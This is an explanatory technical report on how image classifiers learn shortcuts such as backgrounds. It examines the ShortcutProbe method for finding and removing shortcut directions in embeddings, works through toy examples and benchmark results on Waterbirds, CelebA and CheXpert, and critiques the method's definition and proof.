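# Finding shortcut directions inside image classifiers when the shortcut has no human description

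## Image classifiers, embeddings and shortcuts

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "landbird" or "waterbird". Most are neural networks, which learn a rule from labelled examples. That rule can depend on something that merely accompanies the label in those examples, such as the water behind most waterbirds. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. Some shortcuts are easy to spot and name. To find the others, researchers have begun to search inside the network, where a cue can appear as a direction in a space of numbers, whether or not people can name it.

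### From pixels to a class score

A photograph of a landbird, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, gives the network 150,528 numbers. A long series of layers turns these into a shorter list called the embedding. In ResNet-50, the network used for most of the results below, the embedding has 2,048 numbers. The final layer, called the head, computes a class score for each class by multiplying each number in the embedding by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

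*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) describes a classifier as a feature extractor followed by a head. This division is convenient because the extractor does all the complicated processing to produce the embedding, and the head only takes a weighted sum of the embedding's values.

Suppose the embedding has only two numbers. The first represents the bird's shape, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second represents the background, +1 for water and −1 for land. A landbird on water is then (−1, +1). With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters, so let the head compute a single number, shape plus twice background, and output "waterbird" whenever it is positive. A landbird on land gets −1 − 2 = −3, which the head correctly classifies as a landbird. But a landbird on water gets −1 + 2 = +1, so the classifier calls it a waterbird.

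A direction is an arrow in this plane. The shape direction is (1, 0) and the background direction is (0, 1). A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by scaling and adding a given set of directions, so a single direction gives a line through the origin. Projecting an embedding onto a subspace replaces it with the nearest point in that subspace. For example, projecting (−1, +1) onto the background line gives (0, +1), which removes the bird's shape and keeps the water. The head still predicts "waterbird", now with a score of 2. In general, if the columns of a matrix A are K independent directions that span the subspace, the projection of an embedding v is A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv. Zheng and colleagues base ShortcutProbe, their method for finding shortcuts without a description of them, on this formula.

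A direction can combine axes. The arrow (1, 1) responds equally to waterbird shapes and to water, and the landbird on water projects to zero because its two numbers cancel out. No everyday word describes what that arrow measures. The axes of a real embedding have no labels either, and many directions are presumably mixtures like this one.

Training may put so much weight on the background partly because backgrounds usually take up more of a photograph than the object does. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained networks on artificial data with two underlying numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and the shortcut feature less often, but they made the shortcut easier to extract by amplifying its share of the input. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the shortcut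 than on the core feature. Linear models showed little of this bias, while a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. In a version with pictures, the colours of a circle and a square carried the two features, and a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it predicted the label less well.

### Shortcuts and groups

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Standard benchmarks cannot expose a shortcut because their test images come from the same source as the training images. In the paper's toy example, stars always appear in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and moons always appear in the other two corners. A network could tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels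 (moons are smaller) or by location, and all three rules would pass a test on more pictures of the same kind. The trained network had learned location, so it did no better than guessing once stars and moons could appear in any corner.

They recount a real case in which a classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays partly by recognising the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and using that hospital's pneumonia rate. They also mention patterns almost invisible to the human eye. They acknowledge that their definition depends on human judgement, because someone has to decide which rule was intended.

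Researchers measure the damage from a known shortcut using a spurious attribute, a property of the image that correlates with the label in the data but doesn't define the class. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) group images by class and attribute value, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The table shows why average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one group. The image counts are from Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds dataset, and the accuracies are invented.

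| Group | Training images | Rule that uses the background alone | A more typical classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 100% | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0% | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 100% | 97% |
| Average over all 4,795 images | | 95.0% | 97.4% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 60% |

A rule that uses only the background and ignores the bird is right 95% of the time. In the last column, errors on waterbirds on land lower the average by less than half a percentage point. The figures are invented but close to real results. Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on new images. Their average weights each group by its share of the training data. In the test set, they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so the background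 rule would score exactly 50% there.

### Three datasets

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto land or water scenes from another. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background.

CelebA contains celebrity faces. The classifier has to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.

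*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital. A program extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports. Studies of shortcuts usually reduce these labels to two classes, "No Finding" and any finding, and use the six combinations of race (White, Black, Other) and gender as the attribute.

CheXpert fits the scheme badly. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured the association between attribute and label with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.87 on Waterbirds, 0.31 on CelebA and 0.03 on CheXpert, where race and gender hardly predict the diagnosis. However, CheXpert's classes are very uneven. About 90% of scans show some finding, so a classifier that always answered "finding" would be right on all of those and wrong on every clear scan, whatever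 the patient's race or gender.

Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.7% on CheXpert in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. Rebalancing the two classes during training raised it to 74.3% without using race or gender, so poor accuracy on one group can have causes other than a shortcut. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a classifier ranked CheXpert scans better for men than for women (0.853 against 0.798, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance). Men make up 65.6% of that dataset, and the gap could come from the shortage of women's scans as easily as from reliance on sex.

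### Ordinary training and last-layer retraining

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation. It adjusts all the parameters θ of the network f so as to make the average loss small:

(1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of the N training images, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong or low-confidence answer. Every image counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the terms in the sum. Sagawa and colleagues' networks reached 100% training accuracy on every group, including those 56 images, but were less accurate on new waterbirds on land. Their remedy, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. With early stopping, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0%, but it requires knowing the group of every training image.

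Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a method that takes less computation. They train a network as usual, freeze everything up to the embedding, and replace the head with one fitted on a small set of images in which all groups are equally large. In the two-number example, this might change the head from shape plus twice background to twice shape plus half background. The landbird on water then scores −1.5, so the classifier labels it correctly.

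The repair can work only if the embedding already contains information about the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a network on images whose background always matched the bird's class. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but rose to 94% when they put the same birds on a plain grey background. That is about as high as for a network trained on data with no link between bird and background. So the embedding did contain the information about the bird, but the head gave too much weight to the background.

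On standard Waterbirds, the new head raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The balanced sets used to fit the head were small. For Waterbirds, each fit used 532 images, 133 from each of the four groups, because the rarest groups in the validation data (images held back from training) have only 133 images each.

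The embedding does not always contain the information a new head would need. Kirichenko and colleagues tested artificial images with an easy digit above a car or truck. When the digit always matched the class, they could no longer recover the vehicle from the embedding with high accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, rebalancing the head helped considerably where a spurious correlation or uneven classes dominated, but did not help where some attribute values were merely rare. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical images and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group and still leave the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

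The baselines for such comparisons vary from paper to paper. For ordinary training of a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, Yang and colleagues 69.1%, Kirichenko and colleagues 74.9%, and Zheng and colleagues 80.3%. This spread is larger than the gain from many remedies, so comparing figures from different papers is of little use.

### The cost of group labels

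A group label records both the class of an image and its spurious attribute. Waterbirds comes with these labels because its makers chose the background of each image. For other datasets, someone has to inspect the images, which Zheng and colleagues note takes labour and often expert knowledge. Last-layer retraining needs only a few hundred labelled images, but they must include enough of the rarest group. CelebA's validation data contain 182 blond men among 19,867 faces, and someone has to sort through the faces to find them.

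Labelling an attribute takes work, but the bigger problem is that someone has to think of the attribute first. Sagawa and colleagues say that their groups come from prior knowledge of the spurious correlation. That knowledge can be approximate. In one experiment on CelebA, they withheld gender and instead supplied "wearing lipstick" along with four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Group DRO over the resulting 64 groups still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when given the true attribute and 37.8% for ordinary training. However, lipstick is a close proxy for gender, and choosing it requires already suspecting a shortcut of that kind.

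Knowledge of the shortcut can also enter unnoticed through the validation data. Zheng and colleagues reran last-layer retraining with class labels only and obtained worst-group accuracies of 90.3% on Waterbirds and 72.2% on CelebA. With group labels, Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 92.9% and 88.3%. The gap on Waterbirds is probably small because the new head trains on validation images that Sagawa and colleagues arranged to show each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. CelebA's validation data remain skewed, with 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men, and the missing labels seem to reduce accuracy far more there.

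Worst-group accuracy depends on the same prior knowledge, since it covers only the groups that someone has defined. Accuracy on the worst class can replace it when choosing between versions of a model. Yang and colleagues found that selecting this way lost an average of 1.8 points of worst-group accuracy over six datasets, while selecting by overall accuracy lost 15.0. This helps to pick a better model but doesn't reveal what was wrong with the others.

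Nobody can label a shortcut they haven't thought of, and worst-group accuracy computed over other attributes may be high even when the classifier relies on that shortcut. But the classifier head's only input is the embedding, so any cue that affects the prediction must leave some trace there. The question is whether one can find that trace before knowing what it represents.

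## When a latent direction counts as a prediction shortcut

Zheng and colleagues look for that trace in the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a network classifies two photographs as "waterbird", but one shows a waterbird on a lake and the other a landbird on a lake. The two embeddings probably share something that pushes the head towards that answer. Since the birds belong to different classes, Zheng and colleagues infer that this shared part doesn't define the class. ShortcutProbe searches for a subspace that contains the shared part, and a second step retrains the head to stop depending on it.

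### The definition

The definition applies to a pair of images. The network correctly assigns image x to its class y. It also assigns image x′ to y, wrongly, because x′ belongs to another class. Call their embeddings v and v′. Choose K directions as the columns of A and project both embeddings with the formula given earlier:

s = Pv and s′ = Pv′, where P = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

The vectors s and s′ are prediction shortcuts if the head still predicts y both when it receives s instead of v and when it receives s′ instead of v′.

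In the two-number classifier (shape plus twice background), a waterbird on water is (1, 1) and scores 3, while the misclassified landbird on water is (−1, 1) and scores 1. Projecting onto the background line turns both embeddings into (0, 1), which scores 2, so both predictions remain "waterbird". Projecting onto the shape line gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which score 1 and −1, so the landbird's prediction changes to "landbird". Only background therefore meets the definition.

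The definition does not depend on what the subspace represents, which Zheng and colleagues count as an advantage over group labels. A vector can correspond to water backgrounds or to a pattern in particular pixels that nobody would think to label as a group.

### Other subspaces that satisfy the definition

The analysis in this subsection is original and doesn't come from the ShortcutProbe paper. The definition requires a projection to preserve two predictions, but not to discard anything. For example, the arrow (1, 2) is the head's list of weights. Projecting onto it turns the waterbird into (0.6, 1.2) and the landbird into (0.2, 0.4), and their scores are still 3 and 1. The arrow therefore meets the definition even though it mixes shape with background. So does every arrow within 45 degrees of the background axis, which is half of all the directions in the plane.

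The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. Let w be the head's weights for one class. The class score of a projected embedding is then w·(Pv) plus a constant. A projection matrix is symmetric, so w·(Pv) equals (Pw)·v. If w already lies in the subspace, then Pw = w and the projection doesn't change the score. Projecting onto a subspace that contains the weight vectors of all the classes therefore leaves every score unchanged, so the subspace satisfies the definition for every pair of images, whatever the classifier relies on.

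Such a subspace can be small because predictions depend only on differences between class scores. One direction is enough for two classes, and C − 1 directions are enough for C classes. ShortcutProbe uses K = 2 on Waterbirds and CelebA and K = 6 on CheXpert. All three datasets have two classes, so this empty solution fits easily. It generally won't fit on two other datasets in the paper. ImageNet-9 has nine broad animal classes and would need eight directions, but K is 4. NICO has ten kinds of animal in varying contexts and would need nine, but K is 8.

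The columns of A are not unique either. Many pairs of vectors span the same plane, and they all give the same matrix P. Neither the definition nor the training distinguishes between these pairs, so interpreting each column separately needs further justification.

### What the training prefers

To find A, Zheng and colleagues freeze the network and minimise a sum of two losses. For each class y, they collect the images that the network correctly assigns to y and the images of other classes that it wrongly assigns to y. The detection loss is

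L_det = the average of ℓ(h(Pv), y) over the classes and over both sets of images

Here h is the head and ℓ is the penalty used in ordinary training. For the landbird on water, the target y is "waterbird", the network's prediction rather than the bird's true class. This loss is stricter than the definition because it is lower for subspaces in which the head becomes more confident in that prediction.

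The extra strictness separates background from the head's own direction. With the usual cross-entropy loss and two classes, an image whose score favours y by s contributes ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) to the loss. The figures below were again calculated for this report.

| Direction | Score, waterbird on water | Score, landbird on water | Mean detection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0.813 |
| Head's weights (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 0.181 |
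| Background (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Lowest possible, about (0.12, 1) | 2.34 | 1.84 | 0.120 |

Background alone and the head's weights both give an average score of 2. But lowering a score from 2 adds more loss than raising it by the same amount removes, so the loss is smaller when the scores are equal. Dropping the shape takes the waterbird's score from 3 to 2, which adds 0.078 to its loss. It also removes the only evidence against "waterbird" in the landbird's embedding, which takes that score from 1 to 2 and cuts the loss by 0.186. The same result holds for any weight a on shape and larger weight b on background, because background alone gives scores of b and b, while the head's weights give b + a and b − a, which have the same average.

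It depends on how many mistakes there are to learn from. If the landbird made up less than about 30% of the images in this example, the head's own direction would have the lower mean loss. ShortcutProbe avoids this by drawing equal numbers of correctly and wrongly classified images into every training batch. Without that balance, the batches for an accurate classifier would contain so few mistakes that training could easily settle on the empty solution.

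In the last row of the table, the best single direction is about 7 degrees from the background axis, tilted towards the waterbird's shape. This small tilt aligns the direction better with the head's weights, which gains more on the waterbird than it loses on the landbird. So even in a constructed example with noiseless embeddings and only two features, the detection loss favours a slight mixture of background and shape. We can't tell from this example how large the tilt would be in 2,048 dimensions.

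### The similarity loss and the number of directions

The other loss, L_reg, is the average of ‖Pv − v‖², the squared distance between an embedding v and its projection Pv. Zheng and colleagues add it so that a prediction shortcut stays relevant to the image it came from. Training minimises L_det + ηL_reg, where η sets the weight of L_reg.

Minimising the similarity loss alone amounts to principal component analysis without the usual first step of subtracting the mean, though the paper doesn't point this out. By Pythagoras, ‖Pv − v‖² = ‖v‖² − ‖Pv‖², so minimising the distance means choosing the K-dimensional subspace that captures as much of the embeddings' squared length as possible. This uses neither the head nor the class labels. In the two-number example, every line through the origin gives the same average squared distance, 1, so the loss doesn't favour any direction. On real embeddings,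 some directions will give a much lower loss than others. The values in a ResNet-50 embedding are never negative, so the average embedding lies far from zero. The first direction this loss selects will probably be close to that average, which reveals little about any one class because nearly all images share it.

A large η therefore pulls the subspace towards the largest components of the embeddings, while with a small η the detection loss mostly determines the subspace. They tried values from 0.1 to 10 and chose 5 for Waterbirds and CelebA and 10 for CheXpert. These values are hard to compare between networks because doubling the magnitude of every embedding multiplies the similarity loss by four.

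They warn that a small K may miss shortcuts and a large K may capture irrelevant information or overfit the probe set. They tried 2, 4, 6 and 8. On CheXpert, 6 worked best, and they note that this is also the number of race and gender combinations in the dataset.

That match is weaker evidence than it looks. With two classes, the prediction depends on a single vector, the difference between the head's two lists of weights. Any subspace the training finds can be described by K perpendicular directions, at least K − 1 of which are perpendicular to that vector and so don't affect the prediction. On CheXpert, the detection loss therefore influences one direction, and only the similarity loss influences the other five. Those five may still matter during retraining, when the head's weights change and the prediction can come to depend on them. But nothing in the training assigns one direction to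 each combination of race and gender, and these attributes hardly predict the diagnosis in that dataset.

### Building the probe set

The network has to make informative mistakes on the probe set. It may make few errors on its training images because it has memorised them, so Zheng and colleagues recommend using images it has never seen. In their main experiments, they use half of the validation data as the probe set and the other half to choose settings such as K and η. They need class labels for these images but no group labels.

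Within each class, they sort the images by loss and split the list in the middle. The high-loss half stands in for the misclassified images and the low-loss half for the correctly classified ones. Splitting by loss rather than by correctness ensures that neither set is empty. From each half they keep the fraction r of images on which the network is most confident, as measured by the entropy of the output probabilities, −Σ p ln p, which is close to zero when one class gets nearly all the probability. Confident mistakes are useful because the cue behind them is presumably strong.

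The resulting probe sets are small. Waterbirds has 1,199 validation images and r is 0.3, which leaves roughly 180 images. Only about 20 of these are waterbirds from the high-loss half. With r at 0.1, the CelebA and CheXpert probe sets have around 1,000 and 1,100 images. In tests of different r values on Waterbirds, the method benefited most from keeping only confident predictions, until the set became too small to train on.

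Splitting a class at its median loss can leave many correctly classified images in the half that stands in for mistakes, a problem the paper doesn't discuss. If a classifier is right on 90% of a class, four-fifths of the high-loss half are images it classifies correctly. Selecting for confidence may not remove them, because an image classified correctly with 99% confidence has an entropy of 0.056 and ranks above one misclassified with 95% confidence, which has an entropy of 0.199.

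### Features that two classes legitimately share

ShortcutProbe's central inference is that a feature shared by images of different classes doesn't define either class. This is reasonable for birds on a lake, but classes can also share features that help define them. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has many such classes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows a french horn that a classifier labelled as a cornet. Both are brass instruments. Suppose some direction in the embedding responds to brass tubing, and the head predicts "cornet" from it alone. The direction then satisfies the definition of a prediction shortcut for this horn paired with any correctly classified cornet. Yet brass tubing is part of what makes something a cornet, and a head that ignored it would lose useful evidence.

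Mistakes of this kind are common. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), a panel of five experts reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large network made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. The panel decided that 298 weren't clear mistakes, because the answer was acceptable or debatable, or because the original label was faulty. Of the remaining 378, 64.0% were confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, and 14.3% involved an object that resembles one of the 1,000 classes but doesn't belong to any of them. The panel attributed only 13.8% to spurious correlations, for example when the network answered "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer in view.

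Peychev and colleagues automated this kind of review and applied it to 962 models. Confusions between similar classes accounted for up to 88% of the errors on plants and animals and up to 50% of those on man-made objects. Their program checks for similar classes before it checks for spurious correlations, so it counts an error that fits both descriptions as a confusion between similar classes, the milder kind. The human panel's figures have a related weakness, since a network may well confuse two breeds because of the lawn behind them. Both studies could therefore underestimate shortcuts, but the underestimate would have to be very large for shared features to be a rare cause of error.

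Faulty labels cause a different problem. Peychev and colleagues describe a photograph labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence. If the network predicts "barn", ShortcutProbe would treat this as a mistake and pair the photograph with correctly classified barns. The feature they share would then be an actual barn. Something similar may happen on CheXpert, whose automatically extracted labels presumably include some errors.

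Two broad classes such as landbirds and waterbirds probably suffer less from this problem than a thousand narrow ones. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) also look for shortcuts in misclassified images, and they explicitly assume that an image wrongly assigned to a class typically lacks the evidence that defines that class. This is plausible when a landbird on a lake is misclassified as a waterbird, but it is false for the french horn.

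Adding a condition might repair ShortcutProbe's definition. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey whose corresponding author, Wenqian Ye, also worked on ShortcutProbe, defines a spurious attribute as one that can occur with more than one class and that is "non-predictive" of the label. ShortcutProbe's definition includes the first condition but not the second. Adding the second would require a way to test it, and researchers disagree about what the test should be. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) examined a sample of publications and found four grounds for calling a correlation spurious: it doesn't generalise to new data (44% of the sample), it is irrelevant to the task (36%), it is harmful (28%), or a person wouldn't use it (18%). Brass tubing wouldn't count as spurious on any of these grounds, but a program can't check any of them from an embedding.

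*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that images and labels pooled from several sources aren't enough to determine which features are spurious. In its example, one feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and another agrees 85% of the time. The first might be stable at 75% in every source while the second varies between 80% and 90%, or the second might be stable at 85% while the first varies between 70% and 80%. The pooled data are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only those data must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one.

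Experiments on coloured digits confirmed this. The stable feature was the digit's shape in one version and its colour in the other. EIIL, a method that tries to infer which source each image came from, reached 67.2% accuracy on new data in the shape version and 17.8% in the colour version. A method that was given the sources reached 66.4% and 84.7%.

ShortcutProbe gets part of the missing information by assuming that whatever the classifier's mistakes share is spurious. On Waterbirds, it gets more from the validation data, where backgrounds are balanced, so a classifier that relies on the background makes mistakes that reveal this reliance. CelebA's validation data are skewed, so the method depends more on the assumption there.

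### A probe set with no errors

If the network makes no mistakes on the probe set, the definition has no pairs to apply to, so every subspace satisfies it trivially. Zheng and colleagues came close to this case when they built a probe set from the Waterbirds training images, most of which the network already classified correctly. Retraining with this probe set brought very little improvement. They nevertheless used training images for ImageNet-9 and NICO, so training images may still work as a probe set when the network hasn't fitted them so closely.

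Splitting the images into high-loss and low-loss halves lets the method run even when the network makes no mistakes, but it isn't obvious what the method then finds. The repaired head from the earlier example, twice shape plus half background, classifies all four kinds of image correctly. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land have the higher losses, so they form the high-loss half. It matters whether images are sorted by the network's actual predictions, as in the paper's formulas, or by the two halves, which the paper's account of the probe set uses as a substitute.

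If each image keeps its actual prediction as the target, the mean detection loss is 0.127 for shape, 0.140 for the head's direction and 0.724 for background. Training would then find the bird's shape, the one feature the classifier ought to use. If the high-loss images instead get the opposite class as their target, as though the network had misclassified them, the loss is lowest for background at 0.474, compared with 0.890 for the head's direction and 1.127 for shape. Training would then find the background, even though it never decides this classifier's predictions.

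A classifier is more worrying when it makes no errors because its shortcut always works on the available images. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, point out that most methods need some images in which the shortcut is missing or misleading. They argue that medical datasets often have none, because their images come from several institutions that acquire them in different ways. If every pneumonia scan came from one hospital and every healthy scan from another, a classifier that recognised the hospital would make no mistakes on held-out scans from the same two hospitals.

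Their own method, SITAR, trains a new classifier on a compressed version of each image, a short list of numbers from which a second network can reconstruct the picture. SITAR measures how strongly each number correlates with the label, without looking at mistakes. During training it adds random noise to the numbers, with the most noise on the most strongly correlated ones, and penalises the classifier when the noise changes its output. The classifier learns to depend less on those numbers, though it can still use them.

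This replaces ShortcutProbe's assumption with the assumption that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than the features that define the class. The two-number example violates it, because shape matches the class perfectly, while the correlation between background and class in the Waterbirds training set is 0.87. SITAR would therefore put the most noise on the bird's shape. The assumption is more plausible for real photographs, where a bird's shape probably spreads over many numbers that each correlate only weakly with the class. But a shortcut as complicated as the bird would spread out the same way, so we couldn't expect SITAR to single it out.

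## Removing a shortcut without knowing what it is

Once ShortcutProbe has found a subspace, its second step is to retrain the classifier's head. Zheng and colleagues freeze the feature extractor, so each image keeps its embedding and only the weights applied to it change. They want a head that classifies images correctly from the whole embedding but not from the prediction shortcuts alone.

### The retraining objective

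The objective combines two losses. One is the ordinary loss on whole embeddings, and the other is the same loss on their projections:

L_ori = the average of ℓ(h(v), y) and L_spu = the average of ℓ(h(Pv), y)

Here y is the true class, so the target for the landbird on water is "landbird". In the detection step it was "waterbird", the network's wrong answer. Each batch contains equal numbers of correctly and wrongly classified images from each class. Training minimises λ·L_ori/L_spu, which rewards a low loss on the whole embedding and a high loss on the projection.

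Zheng and colleagues call λ the regularisation strength, but raising it works much like raising the learning rate. It makes every training step larger without moving the ratio's minimum, because λ only multiplies the ratio by a positive constant. It also weakens weight decay, a small separate penalty on large weights. They set λ to 5 for Waterbirds and CelebA and 50 for CheXpert.

The two-number example shows how the losses interact. The head (1, 2) correctly classifies a waterbird on water but misclassifies a waterbird on land. Suppose the detector has found exactly the background line.

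| Head (shape, background) | L_ori | L_spu | L_ori / L_spu |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.681 | 1.127 | 0.604 |
| (1, 1) | 0.410 | 0.813 | 0.504 |
| (1, 0) | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.452 |

The ratio falls as the background weight falls, so training reduces that weight as intended. But L_spu falls too, even though the objective rewards a high L_spu. A head that puts no weight on the background gives every background-only embedding a score of 0, which means a probability of 50% and a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. This is the lowest possible L_spu on these two images, because any weight on the background makes one of the two predictions wrong and raises the average loss.

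In this example, L_spu pushes the head towards relying on the background, and at the starting head it cancels about two-thirds of L_ori's push in the other direction. L_ori reduces this reliance because the background doesn't help to classify the birds once half of the waterbirds are on land.

The shape feature in this toy case is perfectly reliable, and the balance between the two losses depends on the images. If the background matched the class in more than 88% of them, raising L_spu would reduce the background weight for the head (1, 2). Real batches may sometimes be that skewed, because the high-loss half of a class can consist mostly of images the network classifies correctly. L_spu may therefore help more on CelebA than on Waterbirds.

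### Accuracy on the worst group

Zheng and colleagues compared ShortcutProbe with three other methods, using the same half of the validation data for each. JTT ("just train twice") retrains the whole network with extra weight on images that a first network misclassified. DFR is Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining, used here with class labels instead of the group labels it normally needs. AFR also retrains the last layer, but weights each image according to its loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

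| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3 ± 3.1 | 45.6 ± 2.9 | 22.0 ± 1.6 |
| JTT | 86.7 ± 1.0 | 40.6 ± 1.2 | 60.4 ± 4.9 |
| DFR with class labels | 90.3 ± 2.1 | 72.2 ± 2.0 | 72.7 ± 1.5 |
| AFR | 88.7 ± 4.2 | 77.8 ± 1.5 | 72.4 ± 2.0 |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8 ± 0.6 | 83.4 ± 0.9 | 75.0 ± 0.7 |

ShortcutProbe beats ordinary training by 10.5, 37.8 and 53.0 points. But it beats DFR with class labels, which does not involve finding a shortcut, by only 0.5, 11.2 and 2.3 points.

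On Waterbirds, most of the gain comes from the balanced backgrounds in the validation data. The remaining 0.5 points would be three test images if the worst group is one of the two waterbird groups, which have 642 each.

On CheXpert, most of the gain probably comes from correcting the class imbalance. DFR reached 72.7% there using class labels alone. The average accuracy of ShortcutProbe's classifier also fell from 90.8% to 79.0%, as expected if it stopped predicting "finding" by default.

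CelebA gives the best evidence for the method. Its validation data are skewed, so class labels alone leave the link between hair and gender in place. ShortcutProbe still reached 83.4% worst-group accuracy, while average accuracy fell from 95.2% to 91.4%. However, the test set has only 180 blond men. If they are the worst group, the 5.6-point lead over AFR amounts to about ten more faces classified correctly. The standard deviations don't include the uncertainty from testing on so few images, because every run uses the same test set.

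The gain on CelebA could still come from the choice of probe images rather than from the subspace, since ShortcutProbe keeps only images with confident predictions and fills half of each batch with misclassified ones. Zheng and colleagues partly address this by giving the other methods the same probe set, and those methods' worst-group accuracy fell.

They also tried other networks. With a vision transformer (ViT-B/32), worst-group accuracy rose from 69.5% to 88.0% on Waterbirds, from 52.2% to 83.7% on CelebA and from 20.9% to 75.1% on CheXpert. With ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose only from 17.4% to 34.7%. That is worse than guessing on a two-class task, although they describe the method as highly effective on large models. DFR reached 30.3% with the same network, so the problem may be in the embedding, which a new head can't change.

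NICO has no worst-group accuracy, but its test images show each animal in a setting missing from the training data, such as a bear against a white background. ShortcutProbe reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for ordinary training and 86.2% for the best alternative in the paper.

### Random directions and six combinations

Zheng and colleagues compared variants of the method on CheXpert to find out what the subspace contributes. Retraining without L_spu gave the lowest worst-group accuracy of these variants, so L_spu seems to help there, unlike in the two-number example. Retraining still helped when they replaced the trained subspace with a random one, but they don't explain why.

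Random directions are mostly unrelated to any shortcut. If all directions are equally likely, a random six-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional space captures on average 0.3% of an embedding's squared length. The projection is then close to zero, so the head's output hardly depends on its weights and L_spu is almost constant. Dividing by L_spu therefore mostly rescales L_ori. With λ at 50 and L_spu near 0.7, training steps would be about 70 times as large as with L_ori alone. Some of the apparent benefit of L_spu could therefore come from faster training, and Zheng and colleagues don't mention adjusting the learning rate to account for this. Comparing the trained subspace with L_ori alone at a matched learning rate would show whether it does.

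The other notable ablation varies K, the number of directions. The best value on CheXpert, 6, matches the number of race and gender combinations, but six combinations don't always require six directions. If race and gender each shift the average embedding by a fixed amount, regardless of the other, four directions are enough: one for the overall average, two for the differences between races and one for the difference between genders. Six would be necessary only if the averages of the six combinations were linearly independent.

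The match doesn't hold for their other datasets either. For a collection of internet comments that mention eight demographic identities, they chose K = 6, although they also tried 8. For NICO, which has 33 contexts, they chose K = 8, the largest value they tried.

### The proof

Zheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that minimising L_ori/L_spu unlearns a shortcut. It concerns a linear model φ(x)ᵀw, where φ(x) is a list of features and w a list of weights. They start from a result by Bombari and Mondelli about a "spurious-only" image x̃, for example a lake without a bird. The correlation between the model's output on x̃ and the label is at most γ times the standard deviation of the labels times the square root of the generalisation error, where

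γ = E[ φ(x̃)ᵀOφ(x) / ‖Oφ(x)‖² ]

E stands for an average over images. The matrix O is a projection that removes from a feature vector everything that the feature vectors of the training images span. Proposition 1 claims that

γ = E‖Oφ(x̃)‖ / E‖Oφ(x)‖

They interpret this as the loss on spurious-only images divided by the loss on the original images, which is the reciprocal of the training ratio.

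Let a = Oφ(x̃) and b = Oφ(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a·b ≤ ‖a‖‖b‖, with equality only when a and b point in the same direction or one of them is zero. The proof claims equality because a and b are independent, but independence would rule equality out. With a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2), for example, γ is 0, but the proposition gives 0.5. The proof also tries to show independence by assuming that one vector is a multiple of the other and deriving a contradiction, but this step uses the inverse of O, which doesn't exist when O removes anything.

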